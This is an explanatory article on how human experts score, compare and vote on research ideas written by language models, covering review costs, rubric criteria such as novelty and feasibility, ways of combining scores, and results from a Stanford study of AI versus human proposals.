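# Human assessment of research ideas generated by language models: criteria, voting rounds and reliability

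## Why generated research ideas are judged without full peer review

A research idea is a written plan for a study that nobody has carried out yet. Scientists write such plans for supervisors, colleagues and funding agencies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, and one model can produce hundreds in the time a scientist needs for one. Carrying out a study takes far more resources than planning it, so anyone who generates ideas in bulk has to choose which to pursue. One way is to ask experts in the field to score the ideas, compare them in pairs or vote on them. The experts mostly do this without the long reading and written reports that a journal would want for a finished paper.

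### What a generated idea contains

The shortest ideas are one sentence long. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for generating ideas with these models, gives a made-up example. The goal is to make language models more reliable on reasoning tasks unlike those they were trained on. The idea is to have the model write out its reasoning step by step, to sample several answers and keep the most common one, and to train the model further on artificial examples of reasoning.

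A fuller proposal takes a page or two and usually covers the problem, the motivation, the method and the planned experiments. For the same idea, the problem would be that models that solve familiar puzzles often fail once the puzzles change form. The motivation would give a reason to expect this remedy to work where others have not, perhaps that step-by-step reasoning and repeated sampling correct different kinds of mistake. The method would explain how to make the artificial examples and in what order to apply the steps. The planned experiments would name the test puzzles, the existing techniques to beat and the result that would count as failure. Experts in a 2024 Stanford study scored proposals with a similar layout.

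A finished paper on the same subject would also have a table of results. A reader could then ask whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce, whether some of the test puzzles were in the training data, and whether the conclusions go further than the results support. Given the code and data, the reader could even run the experiment again. The reader of a proposal can search for earlier work with the same idea and look for holes in the reasoning, but can only predict whether the idea would work.

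### What full peer review costs

People skip full peer review of generated research ideas because it is expensive. The lack of results does not by itself explain the choice. *Scientific sinkhole*, a study of what reviewing costs in wages, cites a dictionary definition of peer review that covers things proposed for research as well as for publication, and funding agencies routinely send proposals without results to expert referees.

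A journal editor first rejects submissions that clearly do not belong. Two or more researchers in the field then read each remaining manuscript in full and write reports on its faults, with a recommendation. The authors revise, the reviewers may read the paper again, and the editor decides. Machine-learning conferences use a faster process, in which about three reviewers read each paper and an area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs their scores.

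Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated the time that journal reviewing takes worldwide. They started from 4.7 million articles published in 2020 and inferred that journals had rejected another 3.8 million after review. Counting three reviews for each accepted article and two for each rejected one, they arrived at 21.8 million reviews, or more than 130 million hours in one year at six hours per review. The estimate is rough, because the six-hour figure comes from surveys in which reviewers reported their own time, and Aczel and colleagues call the rejection rates they used speculative. It may also be too low, since their database leaves out some journals and they chose cautious values throughout.

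NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate that reviewing the 2026 submissions took about 184,000 expert hours, three-quarters of them spent on papers the conference rejected. They assume two hours per review, which may well be too low. In software engineering, 88% of reviewers spend more than two hours on one journal paper, according to *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026). At six hours per review, the figure Aczel and colleagues use, the NeurIPS total would exceed 550,000 hours.

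The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. At ASE, a software engineering conference, the committee grew from 148 members in 2020 to 326 in 2025, but the average load still rose from 8.27 to 10.45 papers per member. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer.

Grant review is a closer precedent, since its reviewers also judge plans. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members for four funding schemes at two British research councils. The average application cost £24,445 in people's time, of which applicants bore 89%, reviewers 7% and panel members 4%. Only 11% of the people contacted replied, so the exact sums are unreliable, but the split is so uneven that even large errors would leave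 applicants with most of the cost. Earlier studies in New Zealand and the European Union found a similar split. A language model removes most of the applicants' share but leaves around £2,700 of reviewers' and panel members' time for every proposal. The typical respondent also spent fifteen days preparing an application, and that effort used to limit the number of proposals anyone had to read.

### The arXiv limit

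Even finished papers can be made public without peer review. Researchers post them on arXiv, a public repository, before a journal has reviewed them or without ever sending them to one. arXiv does no peer review of its own, but volunteer moderators check that each submission is scholarship of some interest and is in the right category. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at a time.

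Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the rule on arXiv's behalf as a "stopgap". Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators stepped in only when someone went far beyond it. Gault (2026), who covered the change for the technology site 404 Media, reports arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several papers. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council blamed a fairly small group of authors for taking up far more than their share of the moderators' time. The rule has not yet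 reduced total submissions, which reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

These figures count papers, and arXiv may decline bare research proposals, so they don't measure how many ideas language models generate. AI is also only one cause of the growth, because submissions have risen steadily since arXiv opened in 1991. But arXiv's moderators check papers much less thoroughly than peer reviewers do, and even they cannot keep up. Ideas can be produced even faster than papers because they need no experiments or write-up.

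Some researchers would rather reduce the work of judging papers than admit fewer of them. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has let "human bandwidth" decide how much science enters the record each month, when the amount of science people are doing should decide it. Arbuzov and colleagues make a related case against conferences that limit submissions, and want them to change how they judge papers instead.

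A model judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares ideas in place of a person, is one possible alternative to human review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers that well-paid experts had also reviewed. A model from another company compared the reviews blind, as did former journal editors for a sample. Both preferred the AI reviews, which made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is strong evidence about comments on finished manuscripts, but it applies less easily to choosing among proposals, which have no results to show who is right. A model judge would also still need to be checked against expert verdicts or the outcomes of real studies.

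### The basic terms

A rater is an expert who scores, compares or votes on ideas, and a panel is a group of raters whose verdicts are considered together. Raters usually work from a rubric, a document that names and defines each criterion, such as novelty or feasibility, and explains what each score means. For instance, a rubric might reserve the lowest feasibility score for studies that need equipment no ordinary laboratory has. Many organisers also ask raters to give the whole idea an overall score, separate from the criterion scores.

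In blind review, the organisers hide information that could sway a rater. Journals with double-blind review hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other. With generated ideas, organisers also need to hide whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Agreement is how often, or how closely, different raters give the same verdict on the same idea. Reliability is the share of the variation in a panel's scores that a second, similar panel would reproduce. Validity is how well the scores measure what they are meant to measure, which here is the quality of the research.

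A ranking can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose a shopkeeper wants the sweetest melons in a crate and asks two assistants to rank them by size. The two lists will match almost perfectly, and would match again tomorrow, so the ranking is highly reliable. But if big melons are no sweeter than small ones, it will not help the shopkeeper find the sweetest. A valid ranking, however, has to be reliable. If the assistants tasted the melons with heavy colds and produced unrelated lists, at least one list would have to be a poor guide to sweetness, and the shopkeeper could not tell which.

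Statisticians make the same point in terms of measurement. *Rejoinder* (2026), part of a published discussion of an experiment at the machine-learning conference ICML, treats peer review as an attempt to estimate a paper's quality. It describes a model by Wang and Shi in which review scores are noisy measurements with both bias and variance. Variance is the scatter that arises when, for example, one rater is tired and another loves the topic, and adding raters averages it out. Adding raters does not remove a bias they all share. Shared bias doesn't lower reliability either, so comparing one panel with another won't reveal it. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that their own simulation of peer review has this limitation, because it counts any taste shared by every reader as quality, whether or not that taste is right.

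### Three cheaper procedures

Organisers who cannot run full peer review have three main substitutes. In scoring, each rater reads an idea alone and gives it a number on each criterion. In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two ideas side by side and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In voting by rounds, a panel votes, the organisers drop the weakest ideas or let raters revise their verdicts, and the panel votes again. Organisers can combine these methods, for instance by scoring every idea once and then comparing only the highest-scoring ideas.

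All of these methods save time because the rater reads about a page instead of a whole paper and gives a number or a choice instead of writing a report. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that an expert needs six minutes to read a short summary and rank it among nine others. At that speed, having three raters assess each of 1,000 ideas would take 300 hours in total, compared with 6,000 hours for three full reviews of each idea at two hours per review. A two-page proposal would take longer than six minutes to assess, but even at several times that length, rating would be much faster than full review.

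Astronomers who apply for telescope time at the ALMA observatory rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten, and have ranked more than 8,000 over five cycles. Arbuzov and colleagues report that these rankings showed the same broad trends as those of the earlier expert panels. But ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the new ranking from the effect of anonymity.

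### The argument for a small panel

Anyone who uses one of these procedures instead of peer review relies on an argument like the following, even if they don't state it.

1. Written criteria capture what makes an idea good.
2. Experts can apply those criteria to a proposal that has no results.
3. The verdicts of a few raters combine into a stable ranking.
4. That ranking tracks how the research turns out.

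Therefore, a small panel can stand in for peer review when the task is to select ideas.

Written criteria may miss some quality that experts recognise but cannot put into a rubric. An idea that scored well on every criterion but that no expert wanted to work on would show this. Even the definitions leave room for doubt. Shahhosseini and colleagues require a scientific idea to be both novel and valuable, but "valuable" can mean correct, plausible, feasible or useful, and an idea can easily be one of these without the others. They also find no standard measures for any of these qualities.

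The second premise is that experts can apply the criteria to a short description of an idea, and that their ratings reflect the idea rather than the prose. But experts may know what "feasible" means and still be unable to tell from two pages whether an experiment would run. They may also be responding to the prose, which is a serious worry because language models write fluently whether or not the idea is sound.

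If a ranking is stable, a different panel of three experts with similar backgrounds should put mostly the same ideas at the top. Even a panel of competent experts can produce an unstable ranking, because experts want different things from research.

A panel's ranking is valid if it tracks how the research turns out. It would fail to do so if the panel agreed on the wrong ideas, or if execution, the work of carrying out the study and writing it up, mattered so much that the starting idea hardly affected the result. Validity is probably the hardest premise to test, because the ideas a panel rejects rarely become studies and nobody learns what they would have produced. Evidence from grant agencies is limited too. Pollitt and colleagues know of no systematic attempt to link how funders review proposals to the research that follows, beyond studies of immediate outputs such as publications.

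A panel that made the same mistakes as peer review at a twentieth of the price would still be a fair substitute for it. King and Worthington list low agreement between reviewers, missed errors and resistance to unorthodox findings among peer review's well-known faults. Unlike a journal's reviewers, the panel does not have to certify that anything is true or help authors improve their work.

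## What the criteria mean: logic, correctness, detail, novelty and feasibility

The case for a small panel starts from the claim that written criteria capture what makes a research idea good. That claim is hard to test while the criteria are loosely defined. If two experts give the same proposal 3 and 8 for feasibility, they may disagree about the proposal, or one may be scoring how easy the study would be to run and the other how likely it is to work.

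### Logic and correctness

A proposal has good logic if its method would answer its question, assuming its premises are true. It is correct to the extent that those premises are true. Suppose ecologists want to know whether a river is polluted, and plan to count a mayfly that they believe cannot live in polluted water. If they are right about the mayfly, the count will answer the question. If the mayfly can live in polluted water, the plan is still logical but its premise is false, so more careful counting won't help.

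A careful reader can often check an idea's logic from the text alone, but checking its correctness requires knowledge of the subject, in this case mayflies, that a rater from a neighbouring field may not have.

Correctness concerns the claims a study relies on, not the hypothesis it sets out to test. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses written by language models, including on the probability that each hypothesis is true. A hypothesis that scores low on that scale can still be worth testing, provided the proposal is right about its instruments and the earlier findings it builds on.

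Some machine-learning conferences ask reviewers for a soundness score, which roughly covers logic and correctness. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled them with the soundness scores from the papers' reviewers. Experts can therefore score soundness separately from other criteria, but ICLR's reviewers were scoring whole papers, including the results.

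### Detail, novelty, feasibility and significance

Detail is the information someone would need to carry out the study, such as which data to use, what to compare and what result would count against the idea. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), computer scientists compared pairs of generated proposals and judged specificity by which one gave more concrete technical detail. Some of the worst proposals were too short to contain any. Others were full of technical terms but never defined the method those terms were supposed to describe. Between systems of similar standing, the longer proposal won on specificity in 58.7% of comparisons and on overall quality in 55.8%. This preference may be justified, since longer texts often do contain more detail, but the percentages alone can't show whether the judges preferred detail or length itself.

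An idea is novel if it differs in substance from earlier work. Bao and colleagues warn that "an idea may sound original because the phrasing is unfamiliar". For example, the idea-writing system in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting". The method doesn't depend on quantum mechanics; it has a language model answer a question as several imaginary experts, each with a confidence score, and uses the spread of those scores as a measure of uncertainty. To judge its novelty, a rater should restate it in plain words, then search for earlier studies that collected several answers from a model and looked at how far they differed.

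The meaning of a novelty score depends on whether raters may search for related work. Si and colleagues encouraged their reviewers to search for it and to name it when they gave a low score, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers. Chen and colleagues had their raters judge novelty using only a supplied reading list and their own expertise, so a high score in their study means that the idea was new to the rater.

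Feasibility is whether a particular team could carry out the study with the time, money and equipment it has. Likely success is whether the study would then produce the result the team hopes for. A study of whether a lucky tie raises exam marks would be feasible, but it would almost certainly find no benefit. Si and colleagues score likely success separately, as expected effectiveness. For feasibility, they define the team in advance as a typical doctoral student in computer science with one or two months, plenty of access to commercial models and little computing hardware. This lets reviewers make specific objections. One pointed out that a proposal required further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which takes a great many processors.

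Significance is how much a clear answer from the study would matter to other people, while excitement is the rater's own eagerness to see the study done. A study that finds errors in a widely used test set could matter to hundreds of research groups without exciting the raters. Si and colleagues combine the two in one score by asking how "exciting and impactful" the finished project would be. Chen and colleagues ask how important the problem is and leave eagerness to the overall verdict, where raters say which idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

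### Five sets of criteria

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) used a rubric to collect researchers' scores for generated proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) used another to score objections to philosophical and political arguments.

| Study | What raters judged | Criteria and scale | Separate score for logic or correctness |
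|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Research proposals | Novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement, overall (1–10) | Neither; flaws lower feasibility, effectiveness and the overall score |
| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of research proposals | Novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity, overall quality (one wins, tie, or both bad) | Neither; impossible mechanisms and non-existent datasets count against feasibility |
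| Baig and colleagues | Research proposals | High-level score (problem, question and deliverable), approach, overall (1–5) | Neither; the approach score can reflect both |
| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses | Novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, willingness to pursue (1–9) | Neither; the probability is that of the hypothesis itself |
| Cooper and colleagues | Critiques of arguments | Centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight, single issue, overall (0–1) | Correctness directly, logic through strength |

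None of the four studies of research ideas has a separate score for logic or for the correctness of the claims a proposal relies on. Raters who noticed bad logic or false claims had to record them under another criterion. On Si and colleagues' feasibility scale, a 3 can mean that the method has flaws or that the experiments need more computing power than any academic lab owns. People choosing ideas need to know which, because a lab with more computing power could run the second study, but no lab should run the first. Si and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring two or three sentences of explanation with every score, but these explanations are lost when the scores are averaged.

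### Rating an argument without settling the question

Cooper and colleagues are interested in questions that nobody can look up the answer to and no accepted method would settle, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They assume that people can still tell a good argument from a bad one. They gathered 442 texts that each defend a position, along with critiques of those texts, and scored 951 of the critiques by hand. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people gave a total of 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper gave 946 of these, so most critiques have only her score.

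Every scale runs from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much of the position would be lost if the claims under attack were false. Suppose a text argues that X and Y are each 50% likely, independently of one another, and that either would establish Z, which makes Z 75% likely. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z to 50%, a loss of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks.

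Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. Averaging them would wrongly give half marks to a critique that fully refutes an irrelevant remark, which has a strength of 1 and a centrality of 0.

Multiplying centrality by strength is also practical, because raters often cannot agree where the weakness of a critique lies. That depends on what they take its target to be. One text in the dataset defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, and one critique objects that voters would still have to think strategically. One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are close, at 0.335 and 0.320, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore look only at the product and don't try to settle disagreements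 about centrality or strength alone.

Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, with each claim weighted by its role in the critique. When raters cannot verify a claim, they use their own estimate of the chance that it is true. False asides lower a critique's correctness, but they don't reduce its strength if it also contains a decisive argument. A list of trivial truths can be perfectly correct but have no strength because it refutes nothing.

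Clarity is how precisely a patient reader can determine what the text means, so a dense but rigorous proof scores 1. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, such as a complaint about "nuanced complexities" that doesn't name any. Bad arguments and mere wordiness don't count as dead weight. The single-issue score measures whether the critique keeps to one point. For the overall score, raters multiply strength by centrality, then adjust the result. Insight and good writing might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation might drop from 1 to 0.5 if it is full of errors and waffle.

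One of their examples is about the old philosophical problem of whether a claim about what someone ought to do can follow from claims about what is the case. The text gives this argument that it can: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 1 for centrality and clarity, but their scores were 0, 0 and 0.10 for strength; 0.20, 0 and 0 for correctness; and 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The first premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, since anyone who calls all her beliefs true also endorses her moral beliefs. The same raters gave this critique 1 for centrality, strength and correctness, and between 0.95 and 1 overall.

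Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, and their opening sentences are mostly the same. The language model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. A rater who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have scored the two critiques alike.

Cooper and colleagues also report that raters who disagreed about a conclusion could largely agree on how strong a critique of it was. This is encouraging for anyone who wants experts to judge reasoning separately from results. However, these raters had spent seven or eight hours in meetings about 52 critiques, and they knew a long and exact rubric well. An ordinary panel will have neither that much discussion nor that familiarity with a rubric.

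### From arguments to research ideas

A research proposal is partly an argument that a certain method, given certain facts, will answer a certain question, so centrality carries over well. Misdescribing the only dataset a proposal plans to use undermines its whole argument, while nothing depends on a wrong year for an earlier paper. A rater who only counted errors would treat the two alike. Dead weight also carries over, and helps keep raters from mistaking length for detail.

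Cooper and colleagues note that when a vague critique points roughly towards a good objection, a rater who already has that objection in mind finds it hard to say whether the critique makes it. This problem is common with text from language models, because a correct opening sentence may be followed by an explanation that gets the point wrong. Someone who reads a vague proposal is similarly tempted to fill in the missing experiment and then give the proposal credit for it.

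Other parts of the rubric would be wrong for research ideas. Cooper and colleagues tell raters not to mark a critique down because they already knew the objection, but an experiment that somebody has already done is usually worth much less. They also give full credit to a critique that finds a loophole in a proposed experiment, even when a small change would close it. A panel choosing which ideas to pursue should care much less about a flaw that is so easy to fix. Their rubric doesn't need a feasibility criterion because an argument, unlike an experiment, doesn't have to be carried out.

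### Three proposals for the same study

Suppose a panel is considering three invented proposals on whether chatbots make fewer factual errors when told to check their own answers.

The flag-counting proposal has a chatbot answer 1,000 history questions with the instruction to check and 1,000 without it. The chatbot must flag every wrong answer, and the researchers count the flags. The proposal assumes that chatbots can detect their own errors. If they could, the count would answer the research question, so the logic is good. But chatbots make many errors with complete confidence, so the assumption is false. The whole measurement depends on it, so correctness is low. One of Si and colleagues' reviewers, assessing a real idea of this kind, called the assumption that a model can mostly flag its own false statements "quite tricky".

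The vague proposal starts from the observations that chatbots make factual errors and that people often catch their own mistakes on a second look. The plan is to test several checking strategies on suitable questions against appropriate baselines. All of this is true, but it has almost no detail, and its logic can't be scored meaningfully because there is no method to reason about. A rater who gives it 7 for logic has scored a study they imagined. One reviewer in Si and colleagues' study avoided this mistake and wrote that a proposal was so "general and vague" that they could not answer the question on the form.

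The three-wordings proposal specifies 2,000 questions, the reference book for marking the answers, four chatbots and a statistical test. It gives the exact text of three instructions that tell the chatbots to check their answers, and assigns each question to one of them. The detail is excellent and no factual claim is wrong, but the logic is flawed. Because the chatbots are always told to check, the study could show which instruction works best but not whether checking helps.

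The rubrics in use would obscure these differences. On Si and colleagues' feasibility scale, the flag-counting proposal could get a 10, because anyone could run it in a few days, or a 1, because the experiment is flawed. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the three-wordings proposal would be preferred to the vague one on specificity, and raters could record that it cannot answer its own question only in the overall verdict. Separate scores for logic, correctness and detail would expose the faults in all three proposals.

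### Averages and minimum scores

Once raters have scored ideas on several criteria, the organisers have to combine the scores. Suppose one idea scores 9 for logic, 2 for correctness and 9 for detail, and another scores 6 on all three. The first has the higher average, 6.7 against 6, but only the second passes if the organisers require at least 5 on every criterion.

Taking the minimum score is the right rule when failure on one criterion makes the others worthless. Good logic and ample detail don't make a study worthwhile if its central premise is false, which is roughly the problem with the flag-counting proposal. Multiplying the scores also favors the second idea, but it lets every score affect the result. If the scores were independent chances of meeting each requirement, the first idea would have a 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 16% chance of meeting all three, and the second would have a 0.6 × 0.6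 × 0.6 = 22% chance.

Averaging scores makes sense when strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. For example, an idea that scores 9 for logic, 2 for novelty and 9 for significance might be an exact repeat of an important but unconfirmed experiment, and a rule that rejected it for its low novelty would be a bad one. Averaging also suits criteria that overlap, because the errors in several measurements of much the same thing partly cancel.

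Minimum scores are more sensitive to rating errors. Suppose an idea deserves to pass on five criteria, but the panel has a 10% chance of wrongly failing it on each. If the errors are independent, the idea passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Organisers can reduce the effect of these errors by averaging several raters' scores for each criterion before applying the minimum, and by letting authors correct faults that are easy to fix.

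For most purposes, the sensible rule is probably to set minimum scores for logic and correctness and average the rest. Cooper and colleagues do something similar when they test how closely a language model's ratings match a person's. If the person gave a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, they compare only the clarity and overall scores, because the other ratings mean little when the text can't be understood. Otherwise, they take a weighted average of the differences on all the scales.

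Asking for an overall score leaves each rater to decide how much each criterion counts, and raters decide differently. Baig and colleagues analysed recorded discussions between researchers who disagreed about proposals, and attributed 21% of the disagreements to different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to weigh them.

### Whether raters use the criteria separately

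Si and colleagues' reviewers gave an overall score and four scores on separate criteria, so we can see which criteria their overall scores followed. A correlation of 1 means two scores always rise and fall together, and 0 means they show no tendency to do so.

| | Excitement | Novelty | Expected effectiveness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.854 | 0.725 | 0.642 | 0.097 |
| Excitement | | 0.719 | 0.565 | −0.031 |
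| Novelty | | | 0.357 | −0.073 |
| Expected effectiveness | | | | 0.251 |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of their variation that is shared. The overall score shares 73% of its variation with excitement and less than 1% with feasibility. Si and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have paid more attention to novelty and excitement than to the other criteria.

Part of the link between the excitement score and the overall score comes from the review form itself. A 6 for excitement means that the idea is exciting enough for a major AI conference, and a 6 overall means that it is just above the acceptance threshold of such a conference, so reviewers were answering nearly the same question twice. Excitement matches the overall score better than any other criterion, but it explains that score least because it doesn't specify what the reviewer saw in the idea. This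 is a problem for the claim that written criteria capture quality.

The low figure for feasibility has at least two possible explanations. Reviewers may have ignored feasibility, or they may have treated it as a minimum that stopped mattering once an idea met it. Average feasibility scores were between 6.3 and 6.6 on a scale where 6 means that a student could do the work with reasonable planning, so most ideas probably met such a minimum. In that case, the correlation would be weak even if reviewers did consider feasibility.

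The reviewers judged the criteria separately instead of basing every score on one general impression. Otherwise they would have rated exciting ideas as more feasible too, but the correlation between excitement and feasibility is almost exactly zero. They also distinguished the criteria in their comments. One wrote that an idea would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work".

Chen and colleagues rated 24 AI systems on each criterion, and the ratings on any two criteria had a correlation above 0.95. Raters may still have seen clear differences between the criteria in individual proposals, because each rating pools hundreds of comparisons across many topics, and a system that writes better proposals in general will score higher on every criterion. Specificity followed overall quality most closely, which is consistent with raters rewarding fully worked-out plans.

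Bao and colleagues have better evidence, from 25,139 sets of ratings, that scientists judge the criteria separately. They trained a language model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel, then used it to predict which one the same scientist would find more feasible. It was right 41% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so the scientists evidently meant different things by the two words. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI proposals with published papers in blinded expert review, also suggests that experts separate the criteria. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, a gap that would not have appeared if the experts were simply responding to polish.

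How raters weigh the separate criteria depends on the overall question they are asked. Bao and colleagues asked scientists whether they would pursue a hypothesis in their own future work, and the probability that it was true counted more than twice as much as its novelty or its feasibility. Si and colleagues' reviewers were thinking about conference acceptance, and their overall scores tracked excitement and novelty. The two studies differ in their statistics, ideas and fields, but one would expect this contrast between people risking their own time and people judging a competition. An organiser who wants ideas for a laboratory to carry out should be wary of an overall score defined by what a conference would accept.

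### When a computer checks correctness

Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct without a human rater. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In such a proof, logic and correctness are the same criterion, because each step must follow from earlier ones and the chain begins with accepted axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what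 mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is much shorter than the proof.

The check doesn't assess the other criteria. A 76,000-line version appeared within days, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it also passed. Both versions are correct, but one is far more useful to anyone who hopes to learn from the proof. The correctness of a proposed experiment can't be settled this way, because its claims about instruments, data or organisms don't follow from axioms.

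People had more to decide about OpenAI's proof on Yang–Mills theory, the physics of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof, released in October 2026, establishes that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and a computer had checked it too. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof that month. But in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but cannot show who thought of it first, so people who knew the earlier work had to judge that.

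## Scoring each idea on a written scale

Well-defined criteria are useful only if experts can apply them to a proposal that has no results. Most organisers have raters score each idea on its own. This is simple to run, but an idea's score also depends on how the rater interprets the scale and how strict they are.

### What each score means

Unless each score has a written description, raters who think the same of an idea may score it differently. One may intend a 6 for novelty as praise, and another as a polite rejection. In the review form that Si and colleagues wrote for their 2024 study, a 5 for novelty means that the idea differs from existing work, but "not enough to turn into a new paper", and a 6 means that the differences are "probably enough". A reviewer hesitating between the two scores therefore has to decide whether the differences are enough for a new paper.

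Some descriptions refer to what the reviewer would do, such as the lowest excitement score, which is for an idea that "you would fight to have" rejected at any major AI conference. Others compare the idea with published work. An overall score of 8 puts it in the top half of published ideas on its topic, a 9 in the top 15% and a 10 in the top 5%. Reviewers have to know what conferences have published on the topic to use those scores properly, and two reviewers who have read different papers could reasonably disagree.

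Only the overall scale has a description for all ten scores. On the four criterion scales, Si and colleagues left 2, 4, 7 and 9 blank, so reviewers had to decide for themselves what those scores meant. The steps are also uneven, although averaging the scores treats them as equal. On the novelty scale, going from 5 to 6 changes an idea from unpublishable to publishable, while going from 6 to 7 only moves it part of the way from "reasonably" to "clearly" novel.

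### The Stanford study

Si and colleagues studied whether a language model could produce research ideas as good as those of experts. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) disputes the originality of some of their AI ideas but calls the study "the most rigorous evaluation to date".

Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one idea within ten days, and promised another $1,000 to the five whose ideas reviewers scored highest. All the ideas were about prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing its instructions. Each writer picked one of seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics or uncertainty. Each human idea was matched with an AI idea on the same topic, so if reviewers found safety dull, for example, that would lower human and AI scores equally.

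The AI ideas came from a system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were different enough from the rest to keep. The system expanded these into full proposals and ranked them. Reviewers then compared three groups of 49 ideas:

- ideas by the human experts
- the ideas that the AI system ranked highest
- ideas that Chenglei Si, the study's first author, picked by hand from the AI system's output

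The system also picked about a third of the ideas Si picked, so matching results from the two AI groups should not count as two separate confirmations.

All the proposals followed one template, from a title and problem statement to a fallback plan in case the method failed. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. It was allowed to change wording and layout but not content, except that it had to replace older versions of Claude and LLaMA with the latest ones. Outdated model names might have revealed whether a person or an AI wrote some of the proposals. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

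Rewriting can also damage an idea, for instance by dropping the detail that made it work, so Si checked every human proposal by hand for lost content. The paper discloses that he had expected the AI ideas to win, while his two co-authors had expected no difference. A second checker would have been reassuring, because Si's expectation could have biased his check.

The 79 reviewers were mostly doctoral students, and 72 of them had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They chose their preferred topics and received two to seven ideas at random, including at least one human and one AI idea. Twenty-four had also written ideas for the study, but nobody reviewed their own. Each idea got two to four reviews, for a total of 298.

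A review took about 32 minutes and earned the reviewer $25. Reviewing about 130 different ideas took 157 hours and cost $7,450, or a little over an hour of expert time per idea. This is much cheaper than full peer review, but far slower than the six minutes that Arbuzov and colleagues allow for ranking a short summary. Organising the people took the longest. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si said that building the AI system took two or three months and the human study about eight.

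### What the reviewers scored

These are the average scores, out of 10, with every review counted once.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the system | AI ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

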